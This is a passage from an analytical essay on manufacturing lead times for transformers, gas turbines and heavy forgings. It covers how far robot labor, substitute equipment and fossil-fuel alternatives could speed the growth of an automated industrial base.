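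If the maker builds now, it earns $30 million in the first year and then has an even chance of owning a plant worth $300 million. Together these are worth $164 million today, or $64 million after paying for the plant. If the maker waits, it builds only if it learns that demand is permanent. This gives it an even chance of gaining $200 million, which is worth $91 million today. Building now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $27 million more.

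In this example, building at once is the better choice only if

first-year earnings (in $ million) > 110 − 100 × probability that demand lasts

With even odds that demand will last, the plant would have to earn back 60% of its cost in the first year to justify building at once. If the plant would earn $30 million a year, the maker should build at once only if demand seems more than 80% likely to last. If demand were certain to last, any plant that earned more than $10 million a year would be worth building at once.

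A full order book makes waiting to expand cheaper for a maker than the example suggests. Customers who have paid a deposit will mostly stay in the queue, so the maker postpones the first year's earnings instead of losing them. Competition makes waiting more costly, because a customer might leave for a rival with a shorter queue. This risk is smaller when every maker has a queue, as the three large turbine makers do now.

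### The busts that taught makers caution

Demand for turbines has fallen sharply before. In 2001, US power companies planned to add 380 GW to a system of 750 GW, although electricity demand was growing by only 2% to 3% a year (Sansom and Schaal, in *Why it happened?*). The US securities regulator announced an investigation of the energy trader Enron that October. Within six months, developers had dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity.

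According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001), GE's 20 largest customers, who made up 70% of demand, had asked by December 2001 to reschedule deliveries for the next three years. Orders at GE's power business fell from $24.5 billion in 2001 to $14.2 billion in 2002, and its backlog shrank from $28.9 billion to $16.7 billion. GE (2002) announced in July that it would cut 2,500 jobs, and forecast that US orders and shipments of gas turbines would fall by at least 80% in two years. Its worldwide sales of large turbines fell from 362 in 2002 to 208 in 2003.

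Few forecasters could have told a maker when to stop building. In 2001, Franus saw no sign of weakening and expected world output to keep rising until 2006. Jason Makansi, a consultant quoted in *More Than Just Hot Air*, was closer when he predicted that at least half of the planned power plants would never be built.

The bust hurt GE less than one would expect from these figures. Customers who canceled paid termination fees, which brought in $0.9 billion in 2002 and $0.6 billion in 2003 after costs. The energy business still earned $4.1 billion in profit in 2003, more than two and a half times its 1999 profit. John Rice, who ran the business, had said during the boom that GE would be ready for a slowdown because it had raised output without expanding the plant. The workers and the power developers bore more of the loss.

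This experience therefore supports expanding within existing buildings first, as GE Vernova is largely doing today.

The next slump was worse for the makers. Slade and Palmer's *Worldwide Gas Turbine Forecast* reports that in the late 2010s Siemens estimated the world would need only about 110 large gas turbines a year, while factories could make about 400. GE shipped 102 gas turbines in 2017 and expected to ship roughly 60 in 2018, according to Turbomachinery International's *Global gas turbine orders could be down by 14% in 2018*. GE announced 12,000 job cuts. GE's *Untangled* describes how the drop in demand left the company with a costly stock of unsold goods at Greenville.

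In 2018 GE wrote down the value of its power business by about $22 billion. Nearly all of this was goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Much of it came from GE's 2015 purchase of Alstom's power business. The write-down therefore reflects how much GE had overestimated future profits, and is a poor measure of the cost of an idle factory. But it probably made managers and investors warier of counting on a long boom in gas power.

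GE Vernova also has less protection from a slump than GE had in the 1990s. GE could keep investing in turbines then because its television network and plastics business were making money. GE Vernova has other electrical businesses, but it no longer belongs to a conglomerate that can support it through a bad decade.

Forecasts for the present boom give turbine makers another reason to be careful about expanding. S&P Global expects yearly additions of gas-fired capacity to peak at 96 GW in 2030 and then settle at around 60 GW. Turbine factories can already make 60 to 70 GW a year. If the forecast is right, the industry will need extra factory capacity for only a few years, and a plant that opens in 2030 will have missed most of the boom.

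### Caution or a physical limit

One reason to think that caution is the main cause of slow expansion is that some expansion is cheap. GE Vernova announced that it would invest more than $160 million in Greenville to help raise production to 70 to 80 heavy-duty turbines a year. A single 270-megawatt turbine would sell for about the same amount at the $600 per kilowatt that Wood Mackenzie projects for 2027. A company that expected these prices to last would have a strong reason to spend several times as much on expansion.

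Makers also expand faster when someone else takes on the risk. Japan Steel Works raised its plan from doubling capacity to tripling it after Areva promised to buy its forgings for years ahead. The wartime examples fit this pattern, since production grew rapidly for years and then fell sharply once governments stopped buying.

On the other side, turbine and transformer makers can point to specific shortages that money does not fix immediately. A transformer maker that doubles its floor space still has to wait two years for bushings, and none of GE Vernova's $160 million goes to the foundries that cast its blades. Very high turbine prices partly support this view, because each maker could earn a great deal by shipping a few more units this year, yet none seems able to ship many more.

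Some of these shortages result from earlier caution. Siemens' older estimate of capacity, 400 large turbines a year, would amount to more than 100 GW at 270 MW each, roughly the average in GE Vernova's plan for 2027. Today's capacity is 60 to 70 GW. That estimate may have included production lines without enough staff or suppliers to run them, and turbines were smaller then. Still, the gap suggests that the industry lost a lot of capacity in the slump. Workers who left and foundries that turned to jet engines do not come back as soon as orders recover, so a shortage of castings limits output this year even if it began with a commercial decision years ago.

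The two explanations therefore apply over different periods. In the first year or two after demand rises, makers can produce only what their existing machines, suppliers and trained workers allow. Over three to five years they can change all of these, and their willingness to invest matters more. GE Vernova's current plans for the rest of the decade imply a doubling time of about seven years, which looks more like the result of caution than of physical limits.

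Even an industrial base that planned its own growth would face some risk in building a new foundry, because fast growth across the economy does not guarantee demand for gas turbines if solar panels and batteries become cheaper.

For a growth model, two and a half to three years is a reasonable doubling time for makers that expect demand to last but rely on human workers. A doubling time of 1.5 years is defensible as a fast case, but only if Greenville's growth started in 1998 and suppliers can keep up. Doubling in seven to ten years is the current commercial pace, and using it for an automated economy would assume that makers there fear a slump as today's makers do.

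## Finding what robot labor would shorten

Robots that could do any factory job would end shortages of skilled workers and let every plant run around the clock, but heat would still take just as long to pass through thick steel. Manufacturing times for transformers, gas turbines and heavy forgings would probably fall by about half, to a few months for a transformer and up to a year for a turbine.

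### Sorting the causes of delay

| Cause of delay | Effect of robots | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of winders, welders and machinists | Remove | Makers can copy a skill from one robot to the next |
| Single-shift working | Remove | Robots can work nights and weekends |
| Construction of new plants | Reduce | Crews can work nonstop, but concrete has to harden and machines have to arrive |
| Custom engineering | Reduce | AI systems can do design work, and buyers can accept standard designs |
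| Transport of outsize loads | Reduce | Makers can build plants nearer to buyers, but heavy trains and ships stay slow |
| Testing | Reduce slightly | Setup gets faster, but many tests have a set duration |
| Safety qualification | Reduce slightly | Paperwork gets faster, but long-term tests of materials do not |
| Heat treatment, drying and curing | Leave alone | Heat, hydrogen and water move through solids at rates that labor cannot change |
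| Uncertain demand | Leave alone | Extra workers do not tell a maker whether orders will last |

Queue time has no row of its own because it results from the other causes.

### Skilled workers and working hours

US transformer makers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to expansion. The work is hard to learn. A high-voltage winding is usually a stack of flat coils, or discs, made from a continuous conductor. According to Virginia Transformer, the worker winds a disc from the inside out, then turns it over by hand with the lathe stopped so that the conductor can continue into the next disc.

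In *How a transformer shortage threatens the grid*, Behr (2022) described assemblers at a transformer plant in Roanoke, Virginia, setting spacers between wires by hand and tying the wiring with nylon string. New employees there get a three-month introduction and then keep learning on the job, so they must need longer than that to become fully skilled.

Few makers publish counts of unfilled jobs, but their hiring plans give a rough idea of how many workers they need. The US industry employed about 15,000 people in 2022. According to the Governor of Virginia, Hitachi Energy's new plant in South Boston will create 825 jobs, or 5.5% of that workforce. The worker shortage has slowed makers but not stopped them. In 2022 Virginia Transformer expected to raise its output from 550 units to 665 the next year, a 21% increase.

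Running existing plants for longer hours could raise output without new buildings. NIAC found that some plants might produce more by adding a shift or weekend work. In 2022 two associations of US utilities asked the government for $220 million in wage subsidies so that makers of smaller transformers could hire enough people to operate 24 hours a day, which some plants evidently were not doing.

A week has 168 hours, so a plant that works one 40-hour shift could work up to 4.2 times as many hours. With two shifts the factor is 2.1, and with three weekday shifts it is only 1.4. Output would rise less than working hours if a drying oven or a large lathe already runs through the night.

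Robots might also save time by making fewer mistakes. A transformer that fails its final test may have to come out of its tank for repair and then go back into the oven. Prabhat Jain, who owns Virginia Transformer, told the trade magazine Transformer Technology that quality had stopped improving, given the workers available and the training they could absorb. His remedy was to make engineers and technicians a fifth of the factory staff.

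### Time savings from automation so far

The best measurement comes from a plant that HD Hyundai Electric opened in Ulsan, South Korea, in 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Ulsan World's First Automatic Steel Core Layering Equipment* described a machine there that stacks the steel sheets of a transformer core. Stacking a core used to take five or six people a week, working day and night. The machine takes about four days, with one or two people watching it. It also keeps the gaps between sheets within one millimeter, half what the specification allows.

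The machine cut stacking labor by roughly 80% to 90%, from 35–42 person-days to 4–8, but it cut stacking time by only 43%, or three days. Those three days are about 1% of the ten months the company needed from order to release when it had no queue.

Putting more robots beside this machine would not speed it up. One transformer at the plant needed 35,000 sheets, and stacking them in four days means placing one every ten seconds without a break. A second machine could work on another part of the core at the same time, but floor space was already scarce. The company was building a separate core factory next door to free room for assembly.

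Other makers can buy similar equipment. *Transformer core stacking automation for smart manufacturing in the digitalisation era*, a Transformers Magazine article by the German machine builder GEORG, describes the automatic stacking equipment the company offers for transformers from 100 kilovolt-amperes to more than 100 megavolt-amperes. GEORG promises steadier quality and less dependence on skilled workers, but gives no figures for time saved.

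ABB Review (2001), the magazine of the Swiss-Swedish manufacturer ABB, reported a much larger saving at an older factory in Athens, Georgia, where automatic coil winding, automated tank manufacture and a fast assembly line had cut cycle times by 90% and labor costs by half. The plant probably made small distribution transformers, which have thin insulation and sell in large numbers. Its results are a poor guide to a 400-ton unit, but they suggest how much time a factory can save when it makes similar products in volume.

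Large transformers rarely offer that advantage because utilities order custom designs. NIAC reported that this variety had held back automation, and that one large manufacturer thought standard designs could raise output at its existing plants by a significant factor. Capable robots would handle variety better than the machines of 2001 did, but they would still work faster on a design they had made before, and engineers would have less to check.

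Turbine and forging plants have published fewer measurements of this kind. Many foundries already use robots to dip wax patterns into ceramic slurry, but each coat has to dry before the next one, so a shell takes days however quickly the robot moves. Forges have long used manipulators to hold hot steel under the press. The work left for robots is mostly setup, welding, grinding, inspection and moving parts between machines.

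### How long heat takes to cross a forging

A forge can heat the surface of a rotor quickly, but the center warms only as heat flows inward. The speed depends on the steel's thermal diffusivity:

thermal diffusivity = conductivity ÷ (density × heat capacity)

Typical handbook values for hot low-alloy steel are a thermal conductivity of 30 watts per meter per degree, a density of 7,700 kilograms per cubic meter and a heat capacity of 650 joules per kilogram per degree. These values give a thermal diffusivity of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ square meters per second.

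Suppose that the surface of a long, round bar goes straight to the furnace temperature and stays there. Solving the heat equation for this shape gives the time until the center has made 90% of the change:

time ≈ 0.48 × radius² ÷ diffusivity

For a rotor one meter in radius, this is 0.48 ÷ (6 × 10⁻⁶), or 80,000 seconds, which is about 22 hours. Because the radius is squared, a rotor half as thick needs a quarter of the time. The same formula applies to cooling, so a stronger water spray does little to cool the center faster once the surface is cold.

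Hydrogen and water spread through solids by the same equation, but with much lower diffusivities. Hydrogen in steel at 650°C has a diffusivity of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ square meters per second. For water in hot pressboard without oil, 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ is a reasonable range, although published values vary widely with temperature and moisture. For a flat board that dries from both sides, the formula uses half the thickness instead of the radius, and 1.03 instead of 0.48.

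| What moves | Through what | Time for 90% of the change at the center |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Rotor, 0.5 m radius | 6 hours |
| Heat | Rotor, 1 m radius | 22 hours |
| Heat | Ingot, 2.1 m radius | 4 days |
| Hydrogen | Shaft, 0.25 m radius | 17 days |
| Hydrogen | Rotor, 1 m radius | 9 months |
| Water | Pressboard, 50 mm thick | 18 hours to 7 days |

The result for the ingot is close to actual practice at Japan Steel Works, which pressed a 4.2-meter-wide ingot five times in three weeks, or about once every four days. Reheating should take less time than the first heating because the middle stays hot, and the piece may get thinner during pressing, but furnaces have to warm thick steel slowly to avoid cracking it. Heat flow therefore probably accounts for much of the three weeks, and robots could shorten the process only a little.

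Heating time depends more on a forging's thickness than on its weight. Kawaguchi and colleagues made the dome of a reactor vessel, 6.8 meters across, from a flat blank 550 millimeters thick. By the same calculation, heat would reach the middle of the blank in under four hours. The finished dome was 460 millimeters thick and would need 30% less time. A solid rotor no heavier than the dome could take several times as long to heat.

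### Removing hydrogen and drying insulation

Nine months is far too long to bake hydrogen out of a rotor when the whole forging takes about a year. Halving the hydrogen at the center would still take almost four months. Pouring the steel in a vacuum avoids most of this wait, because stirring and bubbles carry hydrogen to the surface of the liquid. The steel may still need some baking. Extra workers could not make up for a lack of vacuum equipment at a new forge.

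Transformer makers have no equivalent shortcut, because the insulation takes up moisture during assembly. A thick board takes a calculated 18 hours to a week to dry, which fits within the typical production cycle of 20 to 80 days. The oven must also heat many tons of steel and copper first. A hotter oven would dry the insulation faster, but too much heat weakens the paper. Makers finish drying before they add oil because water moves perhaps 10 to 100 times more slowly through oil-soaked board.

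Makers can reduce the wait by drying thick parts separately and keeping the coils in dry air during assembly. Robots would help because they could work in a sealed room too dry for people to be comfortable. But the physical limits add up to only a week or two for a transformer and a few months for a large forging, which is too little to account for lead times of three years or more.

### Plant construction, transport and qualification

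Hitachi Energy planned to start building its South Boston plant by the end of 2025 and finish by 2028, according to T&D World. That schedule is two to three years long, whereas Tesla's Shanghai car plant took eight months to build. Robots could eliminate much of this difference by working at night and assembling large sections of the building off site.

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships in the 1940s, using sections that other crews had prepared beforehand. The World Nuclear Association puts the average time in the yard at 42 days, which excludes the work on those sections, and suggests that the yards may have pioneered modular construction on that scale. Robots building a factory would likewise depend on the time it takes to manufacture its cranes, ovens and test equipment. They would also have to wait for concrete to harden. Engineers usually rate its strength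 at 28 days, although it can bear some load sooner.

Moving a finished transformer inside a factory is easy, and HD Hyundai Electric does it by floating 250-ton units across the floor on cushions of air. But delivery to the customer takes one to three months. Robots could build more of the special rail cars that carry such loads, but a plant near its customers would save more time by avoiding the sea voyage.

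Manufacturers can qualify faster when they and their government put enough effort into it. China had six manufacturers with the main American accreditation for nuclear components at the end of 2009, and 26 by October 2011. Approving a new material takes much longer. The World Nuclear Association gives 15 years as an example lead time for developing the alloys that hotter reactors would need. Engineers have to learn how these metals stretch and crack after years of heat and load, and adding workers would not shorten that wait. An industrial base that copied proven designs would avoid most of this delay.

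Lead times also depend on demand and on components made outside the factory that builds the final product. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reported in October that GE Vernova was acquiring Trench Group as its own gas turbine orders slowed. Trench makes bushings, for which Patel reported two-year lead times, and the acquisition alone doesn't add bushing capacity. Using robots at a transformer plant wouldn't shorten the wait for bushings, though using them at the bushing plant might.

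### Manufacturing times with robot labor

For transformers, an 80-day production cycle is a cautious starting point. Suppose that drying, standing and testing take 14 of those days and hand work takes the other 66. If the plant now works 80 hours a week, running it for all 168 hours would cut the hand work to 31 days and the whole cycle to 45. If it now works 40 hours a week, the cycle would fall to 30 days. Design would add up to two weeks and delivery two to eight weeks, for a total of about two to four months, assuming that bushings, steel and copper are in stock.

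Evidence for turbines is weaker. In 2001 GE reported cutting cycle times by up to 45% with human workers. A 45% cut at every stage would reduce a manufacturing time of one to two years to 7 to 13 months. GE's best result is unlikely to apply to every stage, but GE achieved it without robots to continue the work at night. A reasonable estimate is therefore 6 to 12 months, and the lower end requires a stock of standard castings and forged discs.

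A rotor forging might take one to two weeks to pour and cool, three weeks to press, four to eight weeks to heat-treat, four to eight weeks to machine and one to two weeks to inspect. Delivery could add another four to eight weeks, bringing the total to four to seven months. Only the pressing time comes from an actual plant. Large lathes may already run day and night, in which case machining would speed up only if the forge bought more of them or used better tools.

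For a reactor vessel, the forge could make all the rings at the same time, in the same four to seven months. Welding and lining them now takes one to two years. Robots that doubled the working hours could cut this to 6 to 12 months, for a total of 10 to 19 months. Mitsubishi planned to cut vessel production from three years to two with human workers, which makes savings of this size more believable.

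The table compares these estimates with current waits. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy put the longest transformer waits at 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).

| Equipment | Lead time today | Manufacturing time without a queue | With round-the-clock robot labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average (measured by survey); up to 40 months (maker's figure) | 10 months (measured at Ulsan); 4–12 months (maker's estimate) | 2–4 months (estimate) |
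| Heavy-duty gas turbine | 3 to more than 5 years (makers' quotes) | 1–2 years (estimate) | 6–12 months (estimate) |
| Heavy forging, such as a rotor | 28–40 months (one contract, for steam generator forgings) | About 1 year (estimate from company accounts) | 4–7 months (estimate) |
| Finished reactor vessel | — | 2–3 years (30 months measured at Atommash) | 10–19 months (estimate) |

The estimates in the last column assume that a production slot is free and suppliers deliver on time. They would be too optimistic for the first year or two after capable robots arrived, while makers were still adapting their factories and clearing old orders. Later they could be too pessimistic, because they assume today's designs and most of today's processes.

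### Why more production lines do not shorten the work

A factory with twice as many production lines can deliver twice as many transformers, but each one still takes as long to make. HD Hyundai Electric had about 100 transformers in production at its four Ulsan factories. If each spent ten months there, the company would deliver about 120 a year. The true figure is probably higher because the ten months include design work done before a unit reaches the factory floor. Doubling the lines would put 200 units in production and raise deliveries to 240 a year. Cutting the time to three months would raise deliveries to 400 a year with only 100 units in production at once, if the ovens and test halls could keep up.

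Some of the work on a single transformer can also proceed in parallel. Several machines can wind its coils while others stack the core, so the slowest part determines when assembly starts. After that, the transformer must be assembled, dried in an oven, filled with oil and tested, in that order.

With additional production lines, an industrial base can therefore order any number of transformers at once, but the first ones still arrive months later. If the number of transformers needed doubles every year and each takes three months to make, the base must start units at a rate 19% higher than it finishes them. If each takes ten months, the rate must be 78% higher.

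## Checking whether the slow equipment can be replaced

Equipment with a long lead time limits growth only if growing industry needs it and no substitute can be delivered sooner at an acceptable cost. Large gas turbines and reactor vessels probably don't meet both conditions, because industry can generate electricity in other ways. Transformers come closer to meeting them, since every large grid needs transformers, but several small units can often replace a large one.

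### What counts as a bearable cost

A data-center developer can pay extra for a substitute as long as the extra cost is less than the revenue it would lose by waiting. In a self-expanding industrial base, an alternative power plant that takes more steel, copper and machinery per kilowatt slows growth, because less is left to build everything else. The substitute is still worth using if it slows growth less than waiting would.

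Damon Binder's input-output model in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* can be used to estimate the most that a substitute could speed up growth. Even if a perfect replacement for every power plant and gas well made all energy free, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7.2 months to 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The calculation assumes that every industry has already reached the right size for fast growth, so it cannot show how much a turbine shortage would matter in the first few years.

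Whether slow equipment can be replaced depends on the job it does. Gas turbines supply electricity, which industry got from other sources for a long time. The first gas turbine to generate power for a US utility started up in 1949, after the huge wartime expansion of American tank and aircraft production.

### What turbine buyers did in 2025 and 2026

Data-center developers have already had to look for substitutes for new gas turbines. The wait for a turbine was 243 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *AI, power and the new geopolitics of energy*. By November 2026, the average wait for a new order in the United States was about six years, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report.

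Many developers responded by buying smaller machines and generating power on site. Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) compared the options in May.

| Power source | Announced for US data centers | Cost per kilowatt | Time from order to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 0.8 GW | $3,000–4,000 | from about 3 months |
| Gas piston engines | 18.3 GW | $1,700–2,000 | 12–24 months |
| Aeroderivative turbines | — | — | 12–24 months |
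| Solar panels | about 22 GW, including wind and storage | $1,150–1,600 | 18–36 months |
| Heavy-duty turbines, including combined-cycle plants | 41.4 GW | $2,300–2,500 (combined-cycle) | 36–84 months |

Solar looks cheap because its price is quoted per kilowatt of peak output. If panels average a quarter of their peak, a kilowatt of average output costs $4,600 to $6,400, not counting the batteries needed to make it steady.

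Firm orders are better evidence than announcements, since many of the announced projects will never be built. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026 alone. Some of those orders are for heavy-duty turbines, so the total overstates how much buyers have switched to other equipment. Most of the equipment is still on order, and by the end of 2026 on-site plants will power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States.

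Individual deals show which substitutes buyers will accept. OpenAI is about to open a campus in Texas with more than 500 piston engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Google plans to use 930 megawatts of aeroderivative turbines at one site and 900 megawatts of fuel cells at another. TechSpot reported that the developer Crusoe agreed to buy about 1.2 GW of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet. The American Public Power Association put one developer's order with Boom at $1.25 billion and noted that Boom had never sold a power product. Other buyers are returning to older technology. *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) described buyers choosing factory-built boilers with steam turbines because gas turbine deliveries had slipped to 2032.

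### Which alternatives developed queues of their own

Buyers of smaller turbines soon had to wait too. S&P Global (October 2025) found that lead times for new aeroderivative turbines were rising to 12 to 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* later reported that makers were scheduling many new orders for 2028 to 2030. By November 2026 the wait for a new 14.5-megawatt industrial turbine was five years. Two used ones had just sold for $12.5 million, about a third of the price of new ones.

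Piston engines have remained easier to get. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* described engine makers as under similar pressure to turbine makers, but Rabobank still put engine lead times at 12 to 24 months in 2026. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data-center orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and most of the new suppliers seem to make engines.

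A likely reason for the difference is that small turbines need the same scarce blade castings as large ones, while piston engines need none. A substitute therefore helps most if it avoids the scarce component as well as the scarce finished product.

The truck industry could also supply engines. The world builds very roughly three million heavy trucks a year. At 300 kilowatts each, their engines add up to 900 GW, more than ten times what turbine factories can make. The engines would need to be converted to burn gas, fitted with generators and run below full power. A truck engine running day and night might wear out in two years, but while the fleet doubles every year, only a quarter of each year's new engines would replace worn-out ones.

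### The price of using engines

Engines are less efficient than large turbines. Rabobank assumes that engines burn 8,000 to 9,000 British thermal units of gas per kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of 38% to 43%. A large combined-cycle plant reaches about 55% to 60%, so engines need roughly 30% to 60% more gas for the same electricity. Scott Strazik, chief executive of GE Vernova, which sells large turbines, also argues that they use less fuel.

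Using less efficient power plants should slow the growth of an industrial base only slightly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, doubling the capital needed to extract each unit of oil and gas lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.73 a year, which adds about a month to the doubling time. Less efficient power plants would increase demand for only part of that oil and gas, so they would probably slow growth by less.

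On-site plants also need spare machines, because they have no grid to draw on when one breaks. Rabobank's *The marathon* assumes 40% to 65% more capacity than the site uses. It estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid power. Over five years, power from engines costs about $107 per megawatt-hour.

Data centers can pay this more easily than factories can. Holbrook and colleagues estimated that a $5 billion power plant supports a data center with up to $100 billion in yearly revenue. An aluminum smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the most expensive on-site power would add more than $1,100 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum, which has usually sold for $2,000 to $3,000. The data-center boom shows that faster substitutes exist, but it is poor evidence that ordinary industry would buy them at these prices. Buyers in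 an economy that doubled every year would be more willing to pay, since a one-year delay would set growth back by a full doubling.

### Using several smaller transformers

Utilities already connect transformers in parallel. The units must have the same voltage ratio and phase shift, and similar impedance, or current will circulate between them and one will overload.

We can estimate the extra material from a standard scaling rule. If every dimension of a transformer doubles, the core carries four times the magnetic flux and the windings carry four times the current, so its power rating rises 16-fold. Its mass rises only eightfold. Mass therefore grows as the ¾ power of the rating:

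total mass of n small units ÷ mass of one large unit = n^¼

Four 100-megavolt-ampere units weigh about 1.4 times as much as one 400-megavolt-ampere unit and lose about 1.4 times as much energy. If the large unit loses 0.4% of the power it carries, the four smaller ones lose less than 0.6%. In return, the buyer can order from factories that make only medium-sized units, and a standard design would save engineering time on each one.

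The scheme works best at moderate voltages. Insulation thickness depends on voltage, so a small unit at 500 kilovolts would consist largely of insulation. The four units also need 40% more electrical steel and about four times as many high-voltage bushings, which already take two years to arrive. Parallel units therefore avoid the shortage of large assembly halls and test bays but make the shortage of parts worse.

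### Other ways around the transformer queue

Aluminum windings would save copper, but aluminum conducts less well, so a transformer wound with it is about 1.3 times larger and heavier for the same output, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. That is acceptable for most industrial uses, but a 410-ton unit would grow to more than 530 tons, which could be too heavy to move by rail. The bigger core would also need more electrical steel.

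Refurbishment is quick but limited, and ESS News describes it as a stopgap for some US buyers. In the earlier example of a region with 1,000 transformers, refurbishing every retired unit would raise growth from 4% to 6% a year, and the stock would still take more than 11 years to double. Buying used gas turbines also has a limited effect, because reselling a working machine adds nothing to the world's total.

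Solid-state transformers are a more radical alternative. They use semiconductor switches to turn the current on and off thousands of times a second and pass it through a small transformer. The voltage in each turn of a winding is proportional to the product of the frequency, the strength of the magnetic field and the area of the core. At 2,000 cycles a second instead of 60, the core could in principle have one thirty-third of the area. Real designs shrink the core less because engineers use a weaker field to limit heating.

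Current products mostly handle a few megawatts at medium voltage. A transmission-scale version would need many modules in series, all insulated for the full voltage, and would probably waste more power than an ordinary transformer. It would also shift demand from steel mills and winding shops to chip factories, which take a lot of energy to build. A factory for silicon power switches must run for an estimated 151 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it, compared with 16 days for an aluminum smelting cell (Part 4).

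Generating power on site removes the need for some large transformers. Engines can supply nearby buildings at medium voltage, so the power doesn't have to be stepped up to transmission voltage and back down. However, each isolated site needs spare generating capacity, so an industrial base that relied on this method would ease its transformer shortage but need more engines.

Each of these methods helps with a different part of the problem, but none replaces transformers across a whole grid. Electrical steel and bushings remain scarcer than finished large transformers, so they deserve the closest attention when judging how fast the grid could grow.

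### Replacing heavy forgings

A growing industrial base can do without reactor vessels because it can get its power from sources other than new reactors. In Binder's model, at projected 2030 costs, an economy that has given up fossil fuels grows at up to 0.50 a year on nuclear power and up to 0.45 a year on solar with batteries. Losing the nuclear option would therefore lower its maximum growth rate by at most 0.05 a year. An economy that still burned gas could grow just as fast without nuclear power.

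An industrial base that did use reactors could build the vessels from smaller pieces. American manufacturers made many of the vessels now in service by bending thick steel plates and welding them together along their length. Making the plates requires a large rolling mill but not a giant forging press. Later designs avoided the lengthwise welds because neutrons from the core can make them brittle, so inspectors have to check them throughout the reactor's life.

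Shorter rings are another option, but they require more welds around the vessel. Thick welds have traditionally taken months because welders build them up in many thin layers. Electron-beam welding joins the full thickness in a single pass. In 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters used it to complete four welds on a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor in under 24 hours, work that the company said normally takes a year. Regulators would still want evidence of how such welds age.

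Makers can avoid forging entirely by pressing parts from metal powder. They fill a steel mold with powder, pump out the air, and squeeze the mold with hot gas at high pressure until the grains fuse. The part comes out close to its final shape, so the process wastes much less steel than forging from an ingot. But the largest pressing chambers are only about two meters wide, and the ring of a large reactor vessel is more than four. Makers would have to press large parts in segments and weld them, or build bigger chambers, which are themselves heavy pressure vessels.

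Small reactors need lighter forgings, so more forges can make them. But some designs still have vessels about four meters wide, and each gigawatt of capacity needs several vessels instead of one. Small reactors will also arrive late, with Rabobank expecting less than 2 GW of them before 2033.

Rotors are harder to avoid because most large power plants spin a generator. Makers have welded steam turbine rotors from several smaller forgings since about 1930, and gas turbine rotors are stacks of discs. But the rotor of a large generator is usually still a single forging. Smaller generators need thinner shafts, which heat through much faster and can be made by many more forges. A plant with hundreds of piston engines needs no heavy forgings for its rotors.

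### What it costs to give up fossil fuels

Engines can replace gas turbines only while there is gas to burn. Part 1 estimates that gas supply would begin to constrain growth at about eight to ten times today's capital stock, or roughly three doublings. Oil would run short after one or two doublings. An industrial base that kept doubling would therefore have to stop relying on gas turbines within a few years, whatever their lead time.

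To estimate the cost of the switch, Binder took official US projections of what each kind of power plant will cost and divided that cost among the industries that supply the plant. The model replaces the fossil fuels used in every industry, including those burned in trucks and furnaces, with electricity. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, but electricity demand still rises by 42%.

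| Energy supply, at projected 2030 costs | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as today | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels with oil and gas five times as costly | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18.5 months |

Switching to solar with batteries makes each doubling take eight months longer, because solar farms and batteries tie up more capital per unit of electricity. Batteries cause about two-thirds of the drop in growth, so the result depends heavily on their price. Binder's growth figure for solar with batteries is 0.37 at 2023 costs and 0.49 at projected 2035 costs. Battery prices have been falling quickly. Energy Storage Wire's *Sixty-Three Megawatt-Hours from Used Cars* cites a BloombergNEF estimate that the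 cost of a four-hour battery project fell 27% in 2025.

The drop from 0.79 to 0.45 overstates the effect of a turbine shortage in one respect, because an economy short only of turbines would still burn fuel in engines, trucks and furnaces. It understates the effect in another, because four hours of storage cannot power a factory through the night and the model leaves out the extra transmission lines and backup that an all-solar grid would need. The figure of 0.68 for solar without storage is even more optimistic, since it assumes that factories work around the clock.

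### Changing how everything else is made

Part 3 of Binder's series considers a broader kind of substitution, in which robots make nearly all goods by different methods. Today's factories economize on workers because wages are high, and they buy machines that last for decades because interest rates are low. With cheap labor and rapid growth, factories would do better to use more labor and buy machines with shorter lives.

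Binder first removed offices, driver cabs and other things that exist only for human workers, then cut construction times to the fastest on record. This gave a maximum growth rate of 0.88 a year. Running every plant more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and using more labor in place of machinery raised it to 1.28. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure.

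A separate calculation used older production methods. American factories in 1947 used more workers but less machinery for each unit of output, which suits an economy with plentiful robots. Binder matched 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 accounts with their counterparts in earlier years and had the model select the cheapest method for each. In the results, heavy industry mostly went back to the oldest methods. Combining the older methods with most of the other changes gave growth of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

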